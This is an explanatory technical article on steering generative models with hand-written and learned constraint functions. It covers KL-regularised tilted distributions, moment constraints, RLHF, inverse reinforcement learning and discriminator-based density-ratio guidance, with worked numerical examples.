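# Learned constraint functions for steering generative models, and how they compare with hand-written ones

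## What a constraint function is and what steering means

A constraint function takes an output of a generative model (a sentence, say, or a picture, or the structure of a molecule) and returns a number, which is higher when the output has more of some wanted property. Steering the model means changing its outputs so that they score higher, usually while keeping them close to what the model produced before. Companies steer chatbots away from insults in this way, and chemists steer molecule generators towards compounds that look easy to make. Some constraint functions are rules that a person has written out in full. Others are neural networks trained on examples, which can capture properties that nobody knows how to write down but can also be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee.

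### A generative model as a distribution

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution that one can sample from. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large collection of real examples, assumed to be independent draws from an unknown data distribution p_d, and a neural network whose parameters define another distribution. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the network's distribution close to p_d. Each run of the trained model then draws a new sample from the network's distribution. The model before any steering is called the base model, and its distribution is p. Descriptions of its tendencies, such as writing politely or drawing hands badly, are descriptions of which outputs have high probability under p.

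A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each position, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler picks one. The probability of the whole text is exactly the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens. For example, if the three tokens of a reply had probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the reply had probability 0.01.

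An image diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images by a fixed recipe until only noise is left, then fit a network to reverse the process. The model gives each image a probability (strictly, a probability density), but computing it exactly requires integrating along the whole path between noise and image, which *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) calls intractable in practice. People mostly use a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability instead. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), a work on image generators, is milder, judging the exact formula cumbersome and the bound a reasonable approximation.

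A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A GAN can generate any number of images, but there is no formula for the probability of any of them. Lai and colleagues call this an implicit model, meaning that only the sampling procedure specifies the distribution.

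This difference matters in practice because several steering methods compare the probability of an output before and after steering. The comparison is easy for a language model, approximate for a diffusion model, and impossible to make directly for a GAN.

### KL divergence

"Close to what it was before" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write q for the distribution of the steered model. Then

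KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. In words: take outputs from the steered model, ask how much likelier each one is under q than under p, on a logarithmic scale, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

Suppose we sort sentences only into toxic and non-toxic, ignoring all other differences. The base model p writes a toxic sentence 10% of the time and the steered model q does so 1% of the time. Then KL(q‖p) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1), or about 0.07 nats. (Over full sentences the divergence may well be larger, since the two models may also differ in which non-toxic sentences they write.) In the other order, KL(p‖q) is about 0.14 nats. The order matters far more if the steered model never writes a toxic sentence. KL(q‖p) is then ln(1/0.9),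 or about 0.11 nats, while KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p gives toxic sentences some probability and q gives them none.

Both directions are in use. A standard way to train a base model is to minimise KL(p_d‖p), which Lai and colleagues show is equivalent to maximising the probability of the training data. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so the model has to cover all of it, including toxic sentences. Steering commonly uses KL(q‖p), where the penalty for removing an outcome is finite, which is convenient because steering often aims to remove outcomes.

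### One property, three constraint functions

*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives a deliberately loose definition of a constraint function. It is a function f from outputs to real numbers, where a higher f(x) indicates a better x with respect to some piece of knowledge. For the property "the sentence is not toxic", for example, a higher f(x) would indicate that the sentence x better satisfies that property.

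The simplest constraint function uses a word list, where f(x) is 0 if the sentence x contains any word on the list and 1 otherwise. Anyone can read the list and score any sentence by hand. But a politely worded threat scores 1, and a sentence from a history lesson that quotes a slur scores 0.

A trained classifier doesn't need the list. People label thousands of sentences as toxic or not toxic, a network learns to predict the labels, and f(x) is the probability that the network assigns to "not toxic". The polite threat may now score 0.2 if the labelled sentences included enough similar examples, but the only way to find its score is to run the network.

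A constraint can also use a rubric, a page of instructions in ordinary language ("give 1 if the text demeans a person or a group; quotation for the purpose of criticism does not count"). A language model receives the rubric and the sentence and returns a grade, which is f(x). The grade depends on the model's trained parameters, so another model may well grade differently with the same rubric. This kind of constraint therefore belongs with the learned ones, or at least outside the class of rules that people specify in full, even though people write the rubric by hand.

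The same steering method can work with both hand-written and learned constraint functions. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) used the same training procedure to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with word lists and with classifiers. The word-list constraints returned 1 if a text contained at least one word about a topic such as politics or kitchens. The classifiers recognised classes such as "very positive" and "clickbait".

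The numbers f produces are only estimates of a sentence's true toxicity or positivity, and their accuracy varies. Because the estimates are imperfect, steering almost always includes some pull back towards the base model. As one of their baselines, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to satisfy the constraint, with no penalty for leaving the base model. When the constraint was the "very positive" classifier, one of the texts that satisfied it began "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". They add that if quality and diversity don't matter, a model can satisfy such a constraint perfectly by generating one acceptable sentence over and over.

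### Hard and soft, per output and over the whole distribution

Under a hard constraint, the steered model must never produce an output x for which f(x) is 0. Many distributions satisfy this, and Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This is the base model's distribution with the failing outputs removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is minus the logarithm of the share of the base model's outputs that already passed. Unsteered GPT-2 used the word "amazing" in about one sample in a thousand, so requiring it in every text gives a divergence of 6.9 nats. For "Wikileaks", which appeared in eight samples in a hundred thousand, the divergence is 9.4 nats.

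A soft constraint makes higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely without ruling any out, so a toxic sentence remains possible. The constraint strength α sets how much weight the score gets relative to closeness to the base model. The best trade-off between the two multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score. Soft constraints suit graded scores, such as 0.2 or 0.97, where any cut-off would be arbitrary, and constraint functions that one does not fully trust.

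The constraints described so far can be checked on a single output. Others apply to the distribution of outputs. For example, we might want half of the biographies a model writes to be about women, which no single biography can satisfy or violate. Khalifa and colleagues express both kinds of constraint as a required average of a yes-or-no feature over the model's outputs. An average of 1.0 requires every output to have the feature, which is a per-output (or "pointwise") constraint, while an average of 0.5 requires half of them to have it, which is a distributional constraint.

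They tried it on a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Before steering, only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. With a target of 50%, steering raised the share to 35.6% according to the paper's text, or 36.7% according to its results table. They also combined the two sorts of constraint, requiring every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. The trained model produced 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women, so it still broke the hard constraint about a quarter of the time.

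A constraint can be hard without applying to each output separately. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) use a running example in which a program labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and each sentence should have at least one verb. They impose this constraint strictly, but only on average over the labellings that the program considers possible for that sentence. A labelling with two verbs can make up for one with none, so the verbless labelling keeps some of its probability. They also describe softer versions, which either allow violations up to a small limit or penalize them, and they note that for every limit there is a penalty that leads to the same trained model.

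### From fixed constraints to learned ones

Much later work on steering builds on posterior regularisation, the framework of Ganchev and colleagues, which was developed to avoid a practical problem. To build the verb rule into the grammar program itself, the program would have to track, at every word, whether a verb had already occurred, and this would destroy the simple structure that makes it fast. It is easier to leave the program as it is, describe the set of acceptable distributions over its answers, and penalise it during training by the KL divergence between the nearest acceptable distribution and its own. However, the user has to describe that set in full before training begins.

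Hu and colleagues studied constraints that the user cannot fully write by hand. Their main example is a generator that receives a photograph of a person and a new pose, and has to produce the same person in that pose. An obvious constraint is that each body part in the generated picture should match the same part in a real picture of the person in that pose. Checking this requires finding the body parts in a grid of pixels, and writing rules for that by hand is impractical. One could train a body-part detector beforehand and freeze it, but it could not then adapt to the new data. Hu and colleagues proposed that the user specify that the parts must match, while the constraint function learns which pixels belong to each part as it trains jointly with the generator. They borrowed the method from reinforcement learning, where the constraint function is called a reward and researchers had already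 worked out how to infer it from examples of good behaviour. Earlier learnable constraints needed extra manual supervision or worked only for small sets of labels.

### Towards the data, or away from it

When part of a constraint is learned, the training examples determine where it pushes the generator.

A constraint function can be trained to distinguish real data from the model's own outputs, as a GAN's discriminator is. Hu and colleagues use a related method. Lai and colleagues give the best possible discriminator as p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + p_g(x)), where p_d is the data distribution and p_g is the generator's current distribution. The score is above one half when x is more common in the data than in the generator's outputs, and below one half when it is less common. Steering the generator towards higher scores therefore moves it towards the data, because the high-scoring outputs are those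 it produces too rarely.

The examples may be sentences labelled by people, or pairs of outputs from which people chose the one they preferred. Such examples don't record how common anything is in the data, so the constraint pushes outputs towards what the labellers approved of, whether or not it is common.

Suppose that the toxic sentences from the earlier example make up 5% of the data but 10% of what the base model writes. The table shows the model's share falling as it is steered. A good toxicity classifier would give the toxic sentences a low score in every row.

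| Toxic share of the model's output | Best discriminator's score for a toxic sentence | Its score for a non-toxic sentence | KL(p_d‖model), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.041 |

As the share of toxic sentences falls from 10% to 5%, the discriminator and the classifier both push it down, and their effects are indistinguishable. At 5%, the share in the data, a discriminator that is kept up to date with the model stops pushing in either direction. Below 5%, it scores toxic sentences higher and would push their share back up, whereas the classifier keeps pushing it towards zero. The model at 1%, which most people would want to deploy, is further from the data than the base model was.

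The biographies are a similar case. If Wikipedia's biographies are mostly of men, as the 7.4% suggests, a target of 50% is a deliberate departure from the data, and a discriminator trained on those biographies would work against that target.

The two purposes can also mix. The body-part constraint of Hu and colleagues draws the generator towards real photographs, but only in features that a comparison of body parts can detect, not in background details such as wallpaper. Hand-written constraints can also serve either purpose. A physical equation that every real example obeys removes only outputs that never appear in the data, while a list of banned words removes sentences that do appear there.

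The meaning of a model's distance from the data therefore depends on where the constraint came from. If it was learned by contrasting data with outputs, a growing distance from p_d means that something has gone wrong. If it was learned from labels or preferences, the designers wanted some distance, but neither the distance to p_d nor the score itself can show whether the model has changed only in the way they intended.

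## How a constraint changes the model's distribution

For a given constraint function f and constraint strength α, a short formula gives the distribution that best balances a high average score against closeness to the base model. The formula is the same whether f is hand-written or learned. Many steering methods that look quite different in practice target this distribution or a close variant.

### Deriving the formula

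Let q be any candidate for the steered model's distribution. Its average score is E_q[f] = Σ q(x) f(x), and its distance from the base model p is KL(q‖p). The best candidate is the one that makes

L(q) = KL(q‖p) − α·E_q[f]

as small as possible. Both terms are sums over outputs, so they combine into one:

L(q) = Σ q(x) [ ln( q(x) / p(x) ) − αf(x) ].

Because αf(x) is the logarithm of exp(αf(x)), the score can move inside the other logarithm:

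L(q) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / ( p(x)·exp(αf(x)) ) ).

This would be a KL divergence if the numbers p(x)·exp(αf(x)) added up to 1, which in general they don't. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

q*(x) = p(x)·exp(αf(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x)·exp(αf(x)).

Now q* is a proper distribution, and Z·q*(x) can replace p(x)·exp(αf(x)) in the expression for L(q). The constant Z comes out of the logarithm, which leaves

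L(q) = KL(q‖q*) − ln Z.

Only the first term depends on q. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so L(q) has a unique minimum at q = q*, the tilted distribution. For any other q, L(q) exceeds this minimum by exactly KL(q‖q*).

In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives the result in much the same way, from algebra and the fact that KL divergences are never negative. The result requires only that Z be finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many outputs, or when f has an upper limit, as a classifier's probability does. Otherwise Z can be infinite. For example, suppose the base model writes a text of n words with probability 1/2ⁿ, and f is the number of words. Once α reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), Z is infinite and no best distribution exists, because shifting probability to ever longer texts always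 improves the trade-off.

### Four outputs

For example, a model might have only four outputs, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and scores 0, 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1, the products p(x)·exp(f(x)) are 0.4, 0.3, 0.544 and 0.739. Dividing each product by their sum Z, which is about 1.983, gives the second row of the table.

| α | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL(q*‖p), in nats |
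|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.151 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 1.213 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 1.986 | 2.219 |
| limit of large α | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.303 |

At α = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the tilted distribution is just the base model. As α grows, the top-scoring output crowds out the rest, and in the limit the model produces only D. (If several outputs tie for the top score, they share the probability in their base proportions. Had C also scored 2, the limit would be two thirds C and one third D.)

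Always producing D maximises the score, but at α = 1 it gives L = 2.303 − 2 = 0.303, which is worse than the −0.4 from leaving the model unchanged or the −0.684 from the tilted distribution.

A and B have the same score, so they keep their ratio of 4 to 3 at every finite α. In general, the tilt multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by exp(α × the difference in their scores). Adding 10 to every score therefore doesn't change the distribution. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling α, so a reported α means little without the scale of f. An output that the base model never produces still has zero probability after the tilt, however high its score.

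The constraint reweights outputs in the same way whether or not f's scores are correct. If D should have scored 0 instead of 2, its probability in the tilted distribution at α = 1 should be 0.074, not 0.373. An error of ε in an output's score multiplies that output's weight by exp(αε), so the same error has a larger effect as the constraint gets stronger.

### The same formula in posterior regularisation

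Hu and colleagues minimise this L(q) in their version of posterior regularisation. They add it, with a weight, to the generator's ordinary training loss and alternate between two steps. First they hold the generator fixed and set q to the tilted version of the generator's distribution. Then they hold q fixed and adjust the generator to reduce KL(q‖p), which amounts to training it on samples from q.

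In this scheme p is the current generator, not a frozen copy, so tilts accumulate. Tilting twice with α = 1 gives the same distribution as tilting once with α = 2. If the generator could match q perfectly and had no other loss, repeated rounds would move it down the rows of the table until it produced only D. The ordinary training loss has to prevent this by keeping the generator close to the data.

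Hu and colleagues found the same objective in relative entropy policy search, a reinforcement learning algorithm. There q is the new policy (the rule for choosing actions), p is the old one, and f is the reward. The KL term stops the policy from changing too much in a single update.

### The same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Engineers who train language models on human preferences usually fix p as the model before this training. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, E_q[f] − β·KL(q‖p). With α = 1/β, this objective equals −β·L(q), so the same tilted distribution maximises it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, where x is a whole sequence of states rather than a single text.

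Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it in any way over the texts that tie for first place. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the problem of a bad reward. Even if f captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could write only one text. Korbak et al. concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the single best output, but reply that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

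They argue that the penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs on evidence. Suppose a judge accepts an output x with probability exp(f(x)), which requires scores of zero or below. The base model is the prior, and the judge's acceptance is the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the accepted outputs have the distribution p(x)·exp(f(x))/Z, where Z is the share of the base model's outputs that the judge accepts. This is the tilted distribution at α = 1.

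This interpretation applies to the four outputs if we subtract 2 from every score, which doesn't change the tilt. The judge then accepts A and B 13.5% of the time each, C 36.8% of the time and D always. Overall, it accepts 26.8% of the base model's outputs, and D makes up 0.1/0.268, or 37.3%, of those accepted, as in the table. Tilting with α = 2 corresponds to requiring the judge to accept an output twice, independently.

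The picture also suggests a way to turn a classifier into a constraint function. If f is the logarithm of the probability that a text is not toxic, the tilted distribution at α = 1 is the base model conditioned on the text being non-toxic, according to the classifier. For a text that the classifier rates 0.97 and one it rates 0.02, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 48.5. If f is instead the plain probability, as in the earlier toxicity example, the same α multiplies the ratio by only about 2.6.

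Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target distribution from the question of how well the trained model approximates it. They also argue that this kind of training works because of the KL term rather than reward maximisation. Reward maximisation without the KL term degenerates, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which approaches a similar target but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This is reasonable evidence for the choice of target, but weaker evidence about how best to reach it.

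The equivalence holds at the optimum, but training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. It describes this early stopping as implicit regularisation, but doubts that the formal result covers it. Bai and colleagues found that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, an observation that Korbak and colleagues mention but leave open. The tilted distribution follows this pattern when α is small, because the gain in score then grows in proportion to α and the divergence in proportion to α², but the pattern is not guaranteed for strongly steered models.

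The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman traces it through control theory in the 2000s and maximum entropy reinforcement learning around 2010. He says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

### Fixing the average instead of the strength

α sets how much the score counts, so choosing it determines the average score. One can instead fix the average score and find the α that produces it. Khalifa and colleagues do this for their constraints, including the requirement that half of all biographies be about women.

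With moment constraints, the user chooses features φ₁, …, φₖ, each a function from outputs to numbers, and sets a target average for each. As with hard constraints, the steered model should be the distribution that meets these targets with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. When the base model is uniform, this is the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the least specific one that meets the targets. The approach therefore generalises the maximum entropy principle, which E. T. Jaynes published in 1957.

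Khalifa and colleagues take their main theorem from the information theorists Csiszár and Shields. If at least one distribution meets the targets, then exactly one of those that do is closest to the base model, and it has the form

q*(x) = p(x)·exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x) ) / Z

on every output that some distribution meeting the targets can produce, and zero elsewhere. With a single feature f this is the tilted distribution again, with λ in the place of α.

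For example, if we require the four-output model to have an average score of exactly 1, the condition becomes 0.1·exp(2λ) = 0.7, so λ = ½ ln 7, or about 0.973. The solution gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.207, 0.156, 0.274 and 0.363, with a KL divergence of 0.316 nats. No distribution has an average score of 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to that constraint. An average of 2 requires producing D every time, which no finite λ achieves. The "zero elsewhere" clause covers such cases, and finite values of λ can come arbitrarily close to the solution.

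The theorem's last part is the Pythagorean identity. For every distribution c that meets the targets,

KL(c‖p) = KL(c‖q*) + KL(q*‖p).

The proof is short when q* has the exponential form for every x, because then ln(q*(x)/p(x)) = λ·φ(x) − ln Z. The difference KL(c‖p) − KL(c‖q*) is the average of this log ratio under c. It depends on c only through the feature averages, so it is the same for every distribution that meets the targets. Setting c = q* shows that this value is KL(q*‖p).

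The name comes from right-angled triangles, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. For any model that satisfies the constraint, the divergence from the base model is the sum of the minimum needed to satisfy the constraint and an excess that the constraint didn't require. For example, a model that produces A half the time and D half the time also has an average score of 1, but its divergence from the base model is 0.916 nats. Of this, 0.316 nats was unavoidable, and the remaining 0.600 comes from changes the constraint didn't require, such as never producing B or C.

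### Yes/no constraints

Suppose each feature is 1 or 0 and every target is 1, so that each output must pass every test. Let b(x) be 1 if x passes them all and 0 otherwise. The exponential factor is then the same for all passing outputs and cancels, which leaves

q*(x) = p(x)·b(x) / Z.

This is the filtered base model from the discussion of hard constraints. In the four-output example, requiring a score of at least 1 leaves only C, with probability two thirds, and D, with probability one third.

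A KL-penalised reward gives a slightly different distribution. If the reward is b itself, failing outputs keep some probability at every finite α. When one base sample in a thousand passes, α must reach 6.9 for half the samples to pass and 11.5 for 99% to pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β tends to zero, that is, as α grows. When β is exactly zero, every distribution whose outputs always pass earns the same maximum reward, so nothing prevents the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

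The filtered model, with a verifier as b, has become a popular target for training language models to solve problems. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) calls it the ideal target because its answers always satisfy the verifier and it is otherwise as close as possible to the base model. However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that a standard reinforcement learning objective can't use it directly as a target. Such an objective minimises KL(model‖target), which is infinite for any model that gives an incorrect answer nonzero probability, as language models normally do.

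### Finding λ

With several features, or features that take many values, λ rarely has a neat solution, and nobody can sum over all possible texts. Khalifa and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw N texts from the base model (20,000 in the biography experiments).
2. Give each text x the weight exp(λ·φ(x)), which is how much commoner it should become, up to a constant.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature. This estimates the average under the tilted distribution without sampling from it, a technique known as importance sampling.
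4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until the weighted averages are near their targets.

About 7.4% of the base model's biographies are of women, or 1,480 in a sample of 20,000. For these to have the same total weight as the other 18,520, each must be weighted about 12.5 times as heavily, which makes λ about 2.53. If nothing else changes, the divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats.

The estimate is weakest for rare features, because weighting can't create examples that the sample lacks. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies, around 28 in 20,000, were about female scientists, so the estimate for a target of making half the scientists female depends on those few examples. The stopping rule is also loose. Khalifa and colleagues stop when the squared error falls below 0.01, so with a single target the estimated share may be off by up to ten percentage points.

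### What the experiments reached

The formula defines a target that a network must then be trained to imitate. Two of the 2020 experiments indicate how closely networks of the time matched it.

Khalifa and colleagues tested a constraint that applies to each output, requiring a classifier to label it as positive in sentiment. They compared their method with Plug and Play (PPLM), which adjusts GPT-2's internal state during generation, and CTRL, a much larger model that takes control codes such as a review rating. Each method continued five openings, including "The chicken" and "The pizza", 100 times each. Under the same sampling settings, the classifier labelled 56% of their method's texts as positive, compared with 52% for PPLM and 28% for CTRL. CTRL reached 78% with settings that suited it better. When the constraint was negative sentiment, their method reached 51%, PPLM 14% and CTRL 16%,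 or 44% with its better settings. GPT-2 also assigned the highest probability to their method's texts, although this comparison favours a method built to stay close to GPT-2.

One distributional constraint set targets for four professions in the biographies at once, using hand-written word lists to identify them. Art was meant to rise from 10.9% to 40% and reached 31.6%. Science was meant to rise from 1.5% to 40% and reached 20.1%. Sports was meant to fall from 19.5% to 10% and reached 11.9%. Business started near its target, at 10.9%, and ended at 10.2%. All four shares moved toward their targets, but science, the rarest at the start, ended furthest from its target.

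Such shortfalls arise at least partly because the network has difficulty imitating the target. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with the constraint that a text contain "amazing". They generated a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. Although these were exact samples from the target distribution, p(x)·b(x)/Z, the model that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated. Further training raised this figure, but the model began to memorise its training examples.

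In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) returned to the task of generating biographies that are all about scientists and half about women. They measured 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women in the output of the network that Khalifa and colleagues had trained, then discarded some of its outputs so that the rest followed the target more closely. Keeping about one text in ten gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women. Keeping one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%, almost exactly the target proportions.

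## How a constraint function is learned from data

A constraint function fitted to real examples estimates how much more common an output is in the data than under the base model. One fitted to labeled examples estimates how likely an output is to have some attribute. One fitted to pairs of outputs, in which a judge has picked the better one, estimates how strongly judges prefer an output to an alternative. Below, f_θ is a constraint function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network.

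### Raising the score of the model's own samples

Hu and colleagues reject the method of learning f by minimising the posterior regularisation objective, L(q) = KL(q‖p) − α·E_q[f], over f's parameters θ as well as over q. With q held fixed, this method raises the average score of samples from q. Those samples may be bad, either because the generator is early in training or because it isn't capable enough, and f would then learn to score bad samples highly.

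The four-output model shows how this goes wrong. Each output gets its own adjustable score, starting from 0, 0, 1 and 2 with α = 1. Each score rises at a rate equal to that output's probability under the tilted distribution, so D's rises at 0.373 and A's at 0.202. All the scores grow without limit, and D's lead over the others widens, so the next tilt makes D even more probable. No real example enters the calculation, so the same thing would happen if D were gibberish.

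### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes as recovering a reward function for which an expert's observed behaviour is near-optimal. This requirement alone is too weak, because a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy version also assumes that experts produce x with probability exp(αf(x))/Z, so better behaviour is more likely but mistakes still happen. One then chooses the θ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable.

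This is the tilted distribution with a uniform base model. Hu and colleagues put the generative model p in place of the uniform distribution and maximise the probability of the real examples under q*. For a single example,

ln q*(x) = ln p(x) + αf_θ(x) − ln Z.

The first term doesn't depend on θ. The gradient of the last follows from the definition of Z:

∇ ln Z = (1/Z) Σ p(x)·exp(αf_θ(x))·α∇f_θ(x) = α·E_q*[∇f_θ].

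Averaging over the data distribution p_d gives

∇ E_{p_d}[ln q*] = α·( E_{p_d}[∇f_θ] − E_q*[∇f_θ] ).

Each training step therefore raises f on real examples and lowers it on samples from the current tilted distribution. Lowering f on those samples is the naive method with its sign reversed.

Suppose that A, B, C and D make up 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of the data. From the same starting scores, the scores of A, B and C now rise at rates of 0.098, 0.049 and 0.026, while D's falls at 0.173 because D is more common under the tilted distribution than in the data. Training stops when q* matches the data. The scores are then the logarithms of p_d(x)/p(x), which are −0.29, −0.41, 0.41 and 0.69, or those numbers plus any shared constant. For other values of α, the scores are divided by α, since the data determine only the product αf.

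A real network can't set each score separately. If f is a weighted sum of fixed features, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the feature's average in the data minus its average under q*, and training stops when the two averages are equal. This is the moment-constraint problem that Khalifa and colleagues solved, except that the targets are measured from the data rather than chosen by a user.

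### Estimating the average under q*

Nobody can compute the second average exactly for texts or images. Hu and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, the method Khalifa and colleagues used to find λ. They draw N samples from the base model p and weight each in proportion to exp(αf). The base model suits this because it is easy to sample from and the KL term keeps q* near it. Calculating the weights doesn't require p(x), so the method also works for a GAN.

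Hu and colleagues note that the estimate is consistent but biased: it converges to the right value as N grows but is off on average for any finite N. The bias comes from dividing one random sum by another. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the estimate is the base model's average. In the four-output example at α = 1, the estimated probability of D averages 10% with one draw and about 16% with two, while the true value is 37.3%. Small samples usually contain no D. Since the method underestimates how often the tilted distribution produces D, it lowers D's score too little.

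The variance depends on how unequal the weights are. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. For the four outputs, the effective sample size is about 51% of the draws at α = 1 and 19% at α = 2. As α grows further, this percentage falls towards 10%, the share of draws that are D.

For large N, the effective share can't exceed exp(−KL(q*‖p)). The requirement that every text contain "amazing" had a divergence of 6.9 nats, which leaves at most one useful draw in a thousand. Hu and colleagues report low variance in their experiments, but there is no reason to expect it for a constraint that changes the model's distribution a lot.

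### Learning the same function with a classifier

A classifier can learn ln(p_d/p) without any samples from q*. One trains a discriminator D(x) on real examples and samples from the base model, with the cross-entropy loss

−E_{p_d}[ln D(x)] − E_p[ln(1 − D(x))].

Minimising this loss gives the best discriminator described earlier, p_d(x)/(p_d(x) + p(x)), and its log-odds are

ln( D(x) / (1 − D(x)) ) = ln( p_d(x) / p(x) ).

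Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation. With the log-odds as f and α = 1, the tilted distribution is p(x)·p_d(x)/p(x) = p_d(x), and Z is 1. In the earlier toxicity table, the best discriminator's first score for toxic sentences is one third, which corresponds to odds of one half. The tilt therefore halves their share from 10% to 5%, which matches the data.

A stronger tilt pushes the toxic share below its level in the data, to about 2.4% at α = 2, because this discriminator compares the data with the fixed base model rather than the steered one.

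Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) built a text generator on this principle in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*. They froze a language model with 203 million parameters and trained a second network to distinguish human continuations from the model's own, given 120-token openings and 40-token continuations. To generate text, they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one at random with probability proportional to exp(f), where f is the second network's output. In physics terms, f is a negative energy, and it is "residual" because it only has to represent the difference between the language model and the data.

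On news articles, the combination lowered perplexity from 17.57 to about 14.6. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The figures for the combined model are approximate because Z has to be estimated by sampling.) The second network had 125 million parameters, while a single language model with 408 million lowered it only to 15.74. Much of the advantage came from the classifier's ability to read a finished text in both directions. A larger second network that read only from left to right gave a perplexity of about 15.6, hardly better than that of the single large model.

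Human judges compared continuations of 333 openings. They preferred the combined model's text to the original model's in 56% of cases, or 59% when the combined model used a larger classifier pretrained on additional text. But they preferred human-written text to the strongest combined model's in 55% of cases.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a good base model. The equality with ln(p_d/p) assumes that the base model gives some probability to everything in the data. The loss also treats real and generated text symmetrically, so if the base model is poor, the classifier can do well by learning that model's obvious faults without learning much about human writing. Reweighting then mostly removes the worst samples, and finding a good sample may take an impractical number of draws.

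### Discriminators that guide a diffusion model

*Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the density ratio to images. At each noise level, a diffusion network estimates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which shows how to change the pixels to make the image more probable. Kim and colleagues kept this network fixed and trained a discriminator on real and generated images, with noise added at every level. They then added the gradient of the discriminator's log-odds to the network's estimate. If the discriminator is optimal, the sum is the correct gradient for the data.

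They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, guidance lowered the FID from 2.03 to 1.77. On the larger ImageNet images, it lowered the FID from 2.27 to 1.83, close to the 1.68 of a held-out set of real images. These were the best results at the time. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator took ten minutes of GPU time to train, compared with 480 hours for the diffusion model.

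Kim and colleagues proved that a perfect discriminator removes the network's error, but not that an imperfect one reduces it. In *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) showed that an imperfect discriminator can make the model worse, and proved that even one with a low loss can leave the guided model arbitrarily far from the data. This can happen because the cross-entropy loss depends on the discriminator's values, whereas guidance uses its gradient. For example, if the log-odds oscillate around the correct ones by at most 0.01, with each full cycle taking less than a thousandth of a unit, the loss hardly changes, but the gradient can be off by more than 60.

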